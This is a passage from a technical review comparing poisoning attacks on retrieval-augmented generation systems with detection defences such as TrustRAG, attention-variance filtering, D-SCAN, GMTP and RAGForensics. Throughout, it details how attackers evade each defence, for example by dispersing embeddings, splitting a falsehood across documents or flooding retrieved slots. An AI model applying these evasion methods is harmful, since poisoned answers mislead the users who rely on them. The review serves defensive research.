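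The attacker cannot see inside the system but can query it up to 25 times per target. Contriever retrieved ten documents, at most two of them poisoned, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the answers. RAGDefender reduced the ASR from 88% to 29% on Natural Questions, from 90% to 24% on HotpotQA and from 83% to 42% on MS-MARCO. It was the most effective of five defences on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, but FilterRAG did better on HotpotQA, reducing the ASR to 15%.

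With RAGDefender in place, PoisonedRAG with two documents had an ASR of only 1% to 13%, so InceptionRAG evades the defence more often. The two halves of InceptionRAG's claim still have much in common because the attacker adds the question and its keywords to both. Dividing the claim also creates a weakness that PoisonedRAG lacks, because removing either document breaks the inference.

The division does not account for most of InceptionRAG's success. The attacker also adds optimised phrases that make the documents seem authoritative. With no defence in place, the attack without these phrases had an ASR of 42% on Natural Questions, 66% on HotpotQA and 40% on MS-MARCO, compared with 32%, 76% and 51% for PoisonedRAG with the same number of documents. The model must also be able to make the inference. On Natural Questions, the full attack succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini but only 46% with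 the much smaller Llama-2-7B.

### Varying style and framing

In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) have a language model write five documents that support the same false answer in different styles and with different arguments. One of the five also casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. This method is closer to ordinary model-written variation than CamoDocs is, and the researchers measured how similar the documents were and how well they worked against clustering defences.

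The tests used 100 questions from each of two datasets, with Contriever retrieving five documents for each question. The table shows results for an attacker with no access to the retriever, averaged over three open-weight models. Each cell gives the result for PoisonedRAG, then the result for Divide and Doubt. SeCon-RAG combines clustering with checks for conflicting claims.

| Measure | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
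|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between poisoned documents | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.63 |
| ASR without a defence | 90% / 91% | 90% / 88% |
| ASR with TrustRAG | 2% / 29% | 4% / 18% |
| ASR with SeCon-RAG | 2% / 26% | 4% / 19% |
| ASR with RAGDefender | 92% / 91% | 82% / 83% |

The variation made the documents much less similar and barely reduced the attack's success when no defence was used. In a separate run, a perplexity filter reduced the average ASR only from 85.5% to 85.2%, which suggests that the text remained fairly natural. These results suggest that a language model can write fluent documents with widely dispersed embeddings, a possibility that Pathak and Sharma's experiments left open.

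RAGDefender failed here even against PoisonedRAG, so dispersion cannot explain the failure. In the separate run, poisoned documents filled 98% of the retrieved slots on HotpotQA, and RAGDefender's method for that dataset can never flag a majority of the retrieved documents. RAGDefender did much better in the InceptionRAG tests, where at most two of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned.

Dispersion may not be the main reason for the success against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG either. Chen and colleagues limited how much wording the documents could share, and their limit equals the threshold in TrustRAG's wording check. In tests with Qwen2.5, the clustering filter kept 91% of the retrieved poisoned documents. Without the wording limits, it kept 43%, and the average ASR under the two defences fell from 44% to 27%. Many of the poisoned documents may therefore have survived because of TrustRAG's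 wording check. Chen and colleagues do not report how similar the embeddings were without the limits, so the separate effects of wording and dispersion remain unclear.

With the same answering model, retriever and TrustRAG threshold, Divide and Doubt had a higher ASR than CamoDocs on HotpotQA (39% against 29%) and Natural Questions (14% against 9%). The questions, scoring and number of planted documents differed, but garbling the text does not seem necessary. CamoDocs has the advantage of leaving out the question, whereas Chen and colleagues add a reworded version of it to each document. They did not test a filter that looks for reworded questions. When Jung and colleagues gave PoisonedRAG a paraphrased question, a language model trained on no examples of the attack still recognised the paraphrases, and the ASR was only 8%.

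Retuning may also be harder against Divide and Doubt. Chen and colleagues tested every defence at its official settings, and a lower threshold might catch more of the poisoned documents. But on HotpotQA, the poisoned documents had an average similarity of 0.71, while Jiao and colleagues' distances imply about 0.79 for genuine documents. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different encoders. If the poisoned documents were also less similar than genuine ones under a single encoder, a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag many genuine documents.

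The attacker in Divide and Doubt achieved this dispersion without changing the target answer. The Adaptive Tampering Attack gives up control over the answer, and there is no evidence that doing so produces more dispersion.

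## Detectors that use signals other than embedding similarity

Poisoned documents with dispersed embeddings can no longer be detected by their similarity to each other, but the attack still works only if the retriever fetches them and the language model takes the wrong answer from them. Both steps leave traces that a defender can measure. SecureCollaRAG used one such trace when it checked documents against other sources. Four other detectors measure how much attention the model gives each document, how natural the words behind a document's retrieval are, or whether a document supports an answer that a user has reported as wrong. Their designers did not test them on documents that a language model had varied to spread out the embeddings, so their resistance to such documents is mostly inferred.

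### Attention as a sign of influence

When a language model writes an answer, it gives each word it has already read a weight, called attention, that controls how much that word contributes to the next one. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) reason in *Through the Stealth Lens* that one poisoned document can override nine genuine ones only if the model gives it unusual attention. Their Attention-Variance Filter, first published in June 2025, tests for this imbalance.

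The model first writes an answer from all the retrieved documents. For each document, the filter adds up the attention from the answer's words to the document's most attended words, then converts the totals into percentages. If the variance of the percentages exceeds 26.2, the filter removes the document with the highest one and repeats the process, up to a set number of removals. Suppose nine documents receive 8% each and a tenth receives 28%. The average is 10% and the variance is (9 × 2² + 18²)/10 = 36, so the filter removes the tenth.

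Choudhary and colleagues planted one poisoned document among ten and allowed the defense to remove one document. They repeated the false passage within the poisoned document to strengthen the attack. Kumar and Sahaym list such repetition as a cue that might make poisoned documents easier to detect. The table gives PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) on 100 questions per dataset, with Wikipedia as the knowledge base. GPT-4o does not expose its attention weights, so the researchers used Mistral-7B's instead.

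| Dataset and model | No defence | RobustRAG, keyword version | Attention filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 75% | 25% | 15% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 2 | 66% | 20% | 17% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 58% | 16% | 13% |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 | 48% | 9% | 18% |
| Natural Questions, GPT-4o | 35% | 5% | 7% |

The filter did better than RobustRAG on HotpotQA, where RobustRAG suffers from reading each document separately, and worse on Natural Questions.

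A genuine document can also receive unusually high attention if it is the only one that answers the question. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two genuine documents support the right answer. In their tests without an attack, the filter removed at least one document for 24% of questions on average.

The filter ignores how natural the text is, so fluent wording does not help a poisoned document evade it. Against three attacks that use natural-looking text, the filter reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on multiple-choice news questions from 37% to 10%. It was less reliable against CorruptRAG. With Llama 2 and open-ended news questions, it reduced CorruptRAG's ASR from 63% to 15% when it counted only the five words in each document that received the most attention, but only to 39% when it counted every word.

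Varying the wording should not help the attacker much either, as long as each document still states the wrong answer. The number of poisoned documents probably matters more, because the model's attention can be spread across them. If five poisoned documents receive 14% each and five genuine ones receive 6% each, the variance is only 16, and the filter removes nothing. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can evade the filter when most of the retrieved documents are poisoned. PoisonedRAG's attack success rate on the multiple-choice questions was 33% even when only four of the ten documents were poisoned.

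Embedding-similarity detectors have the opposite weakness. They work best against groups of documents and tend to miss a lone one. Using both kinds of detector would make sense against ordinary PoisonedRAG. An attacker who planted five dispersed documents might evade both, although the researchers did not test that combination.

### Adaptive attacks on the attention filter

Choudhary and colleagues also tested an attacker who repeatedly altered a PoisonedRAG document to keep the target answer likely while spreading the model's attention more evenly. The attacker had access to the model, the question and the genuine documents the retriever would fetch. Across two optimisation methods, two models and three question sets, the ASR ranged from 10% to 35% and averaged 22.08%. Each test used only 20 questions, so one question changed the ASR by five percentage points.

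The attack took an average of 1.7 to 5.2 hours per question, depending on the combination, and the slowest test took 4.3 days for 20 questions on one high-end graphics processor. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that such attacks are impractical on a large scale. This is reasonable for an attacker with thousands of targets, but someone who wants to change the answer to one valuable question could easily spend five hours on it.

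The researchers do not report how the original documents performed on the same 20 questions, so it is unclear how much the optimisation helped. They favoured questions on which an existing attack had succeeded without a defence. In their earlier tests with the same models and question sets, the filter failed to remove PoisonedRAG's document in about 19% of such cases. The original, unoptimised documents might therefore have achieved an ASR close to 22%.

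Other attacks can exceed this 35%. Zhang and colleagues found that InceptionRAG, which spreads a falsehood over two documents, had an ASR of 72% on Natural Questions against this filter, compared with at most 17% for the older attacks they tested. Their attacker could only query the system, so it evaded the filter without access to the model's attention weights.

### D-SCAN and attention collapse

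D-SCAN, presented in *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, August 2026), also measures attention, but it flags suspicious answers instead of removing documents. The paper reports that the model's attention tends to concentrate on poisoned documents, a pattern it calls attention collapse. It also reports that the model was more confident in its answers under attack, giving its words higher average probabilities. A detector that looks for signs of uncertainty could therefore mistake a poisoned answer for a reliable one.

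D-SCAN divides the attention each document receives by the document's length and converts the results into shares. It then calculates their entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of document k. If five documents each have a share of 0.2, the entropy is 1.61, the highest possible value for five documents. If one has 0.6 and the others have 0.1 each, the entropy falls to 1.23. A simple classifier combines this entropy with other measures of how attention is spread across documents and individual words.

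Ren and colleagues tested D-SCAN on three sets of questions that each require several documents to answer. For each question, they replaced two of the five retrieved documents with PoisonedRAG documents. The table shows how often each detector scored an attacked case higher than a clean one; guessing would achieve 50%. The last row shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model they used as a detector without training it for the task.

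| Detector | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 93% | 83% | 91% |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 87% | 80% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 79% | 85% |

D-SCAN had only a small advantage over Qwen when the system wrote a single answer, as it normally would. But D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, although less reliably than successful ones. It could therefore warn a defender about poisoned documents before they cause an error.

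Some of D-SCAN's success may come from document length. Kumar and Sahaym found that the genuine documents in D-SCAN's test data were exactly 100 words long, while the poisoned ones were 119 to 162 words. Word count alone distinguished the two with a score of 99.9% on the same scale. D-SCAN corrects for length when it compares documents, but the longer text may still affect its word-level measures. Poisoned documents made by altering genuine ones, as in the Adaptive Tampering Attack, would largely remove this difference in length.

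Varying only the wording of the poisoned documents would probably not prevent attention collapse, since the model would still rely on the documents that support the target answer. Filling all five retrieved slots with poisoned documents might hide the collapse, because the model would have no genuine documents to ignore. Ren and colleagues tested neither case, and all their poisoned documents came from PoisonedRAG.

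### Improbable words and GMTP

A defender can measure attention only after a model has read the documents. GMTP (Gradient-based Masked Token Probability), from July 2025, checks the documents before they reach the model that writes the answer. Kim and colleagues designed it to find the odd words that an attacker inserts to get a document retrieved. It works in four steps:

1. GMTP uses the retriever's parameters to find up to ten words, or parts of words, that most affect the document's similarity to the question.
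2. It hides each of these words in turn, and a small language model estimates the probability of the hidden word from the surrounding text.
3. It averages the five lowest probabilities.
4. It removes the document if this average is below a threshold, which is normally a tenth of the average for relevant genuine documents.

On Natural Questions, the average for relevant genuine documents was about 22.5%, which gives a threshold of about 2.3%. White-box PoisonedRAG documents averaged 0.02%, so the threshold easily separated the two groups. With DPR, a widely used encoder, as the retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of these poisoned documents on all three datasets and reduced the ASR from 73–90% to 4–8%.

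GMTP also worked against Adversarial Decoding, an attack that uses a language model to choose more natural words. In the DPR tests, GMTP removed all the retrieved documents that the attack had produced, while a perplexity filter removed only 21% to 62%. The documents read more smoothly as a whole, but the words that most influenced retrieval were still improbable.

GMTP's false positive rate was between 2% and 5%. This rate may understate the damage to retrieval, because GMTP can remove relevant documents that contain rare but important words. On MS-MARCO without an attack, GMTP lowered a standard score for ranking relevant documents near the top from 0.171 to 0.132.

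Kim and colleagues also varied how many words the attacker optimised. They planted 1,000 PoisonedRAG documents for 200 questions. The table shows how many of these the retriever fetched and, in brackets, the share that GMTP removed.

| Optimised words per document | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 (50%) | 396 (70%) | 177 (57%) |
| 5 | 571 (96%) | 781 (99%) | 535 (99%) |
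| 10 | 678 (99.9%) | 833 (99.8%) | 693 (99.9%) |

When the attacker optimised only one word instead of ten, the retriever fetched fewer poisoned documents, but far more of them got past GMTP. On Natural Questions, about 140 remained, compared with about one for ten words.

Fluent text with no optimised words should be harder still to detect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GMTP may miss naturally written falsehoods and that they did not test any. They argue that an attacker cannot guarantee that such text will be retrieved, but this is limited reassurance because black-box PoisonedRAG fills nearly all the retrieved slots without optimised words.

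Perplexity detection also relies on improbable wording, so it provides the closest evidence of how GMTP would perform. Kumar and Sahaym set a perplexity threshold that flagged very few genuine documents. It missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions, with or without the copied question. When they used PoisonedRAG's template to generate their own documents for a medical knowledge base, the same method missed only 6%. How fluent a poisoned document appears therefore depends on how the attacker writes it and on the genuine documents around it. GMTP examines individual words, so it might catch some text that perplexity misses, but well-written variations contain few improbable words for it to detect.

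### Tracing a reported error with RAGForensics

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, April 2025) presents RAGForensics, which finds the documents responsible for a successful attack after a user has reported the wrong answer. It fetches the five documents that best match the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one encourages the reported answer. It removes those that do and fetches replacements until it has five documents that pass.

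Suppose a user reports the system's answer that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. The judging model only has to decide whether a document supports that answer, which is much easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar claim is true. It doesn't use the documents' embeddings or attention weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks on three datasets, with 50 successful attacks for each combination. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. After it removed the flagged documents, the ASR on these questions fell from 100% to zero on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and to between 6% and 12% on HotpotQA. The share of correct answers rose from zero to between 40% and 84%. Removing poisoned documents did not always restore a correct answer, because the model still had to find one in the remaining documents.

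Attackers who knew about RAGForensics tried to mislead the judging model by inserting either the correct answer or a statement that the document supported it. RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7% of the documents in any combination.

Neither test varied the documents to spread out their embeddings, but such variation should have little effect, because the model judges each document separately and five documents with different styles and arguments would all still support the reported answer. Dividing the claim between documents is a more serious threat, because no single document then needs to support the answer. *InceptionRAG* reports an ASR of at least 48% on every dataset against a version of RAGForensics adapted to filter documents before the system answers. This does not test tracing after a report, when the judging model knows which answer was wrong.

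Zhang and colleagues state that RAGForensics cannot trace untargeted attacks, in which poisoned documents cause random wrong answers. The Adaptive Tampering Attack has no target answer, but each altered document contains a specific falsehood. If a user reported a wrong diagnosis, RAGForensics could probably find the clinical note that contained it. Other altered notes with different falsehoods would stay in the knowledge base until someone reported the errors they caused.

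This dependence on reports is the method's main weakness. People often ask a question because they do not know the answer, so a plausible falsehood may go unreported. Zhang and colleagues collected their reports by selecting answers that matched the attacker's target, and did not measure how often real users would notice these answers.

False reports could also make RAGForensics flag genuine documents, because the judging model is instructed to ignore whether the reported answer is true. If someone reported "Sam Altman" as a wrong answer, the model could flag every document that correctly names him. Zhang and colleagues propose asking the question again after the removals and treating the error as unrelated to poisoning if the answer stays the same. That check might not help, since removing all the correct documents could change the answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test malicious reports,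 but an operator would need to verify that an answer is wrong before deleting the documents that support it.
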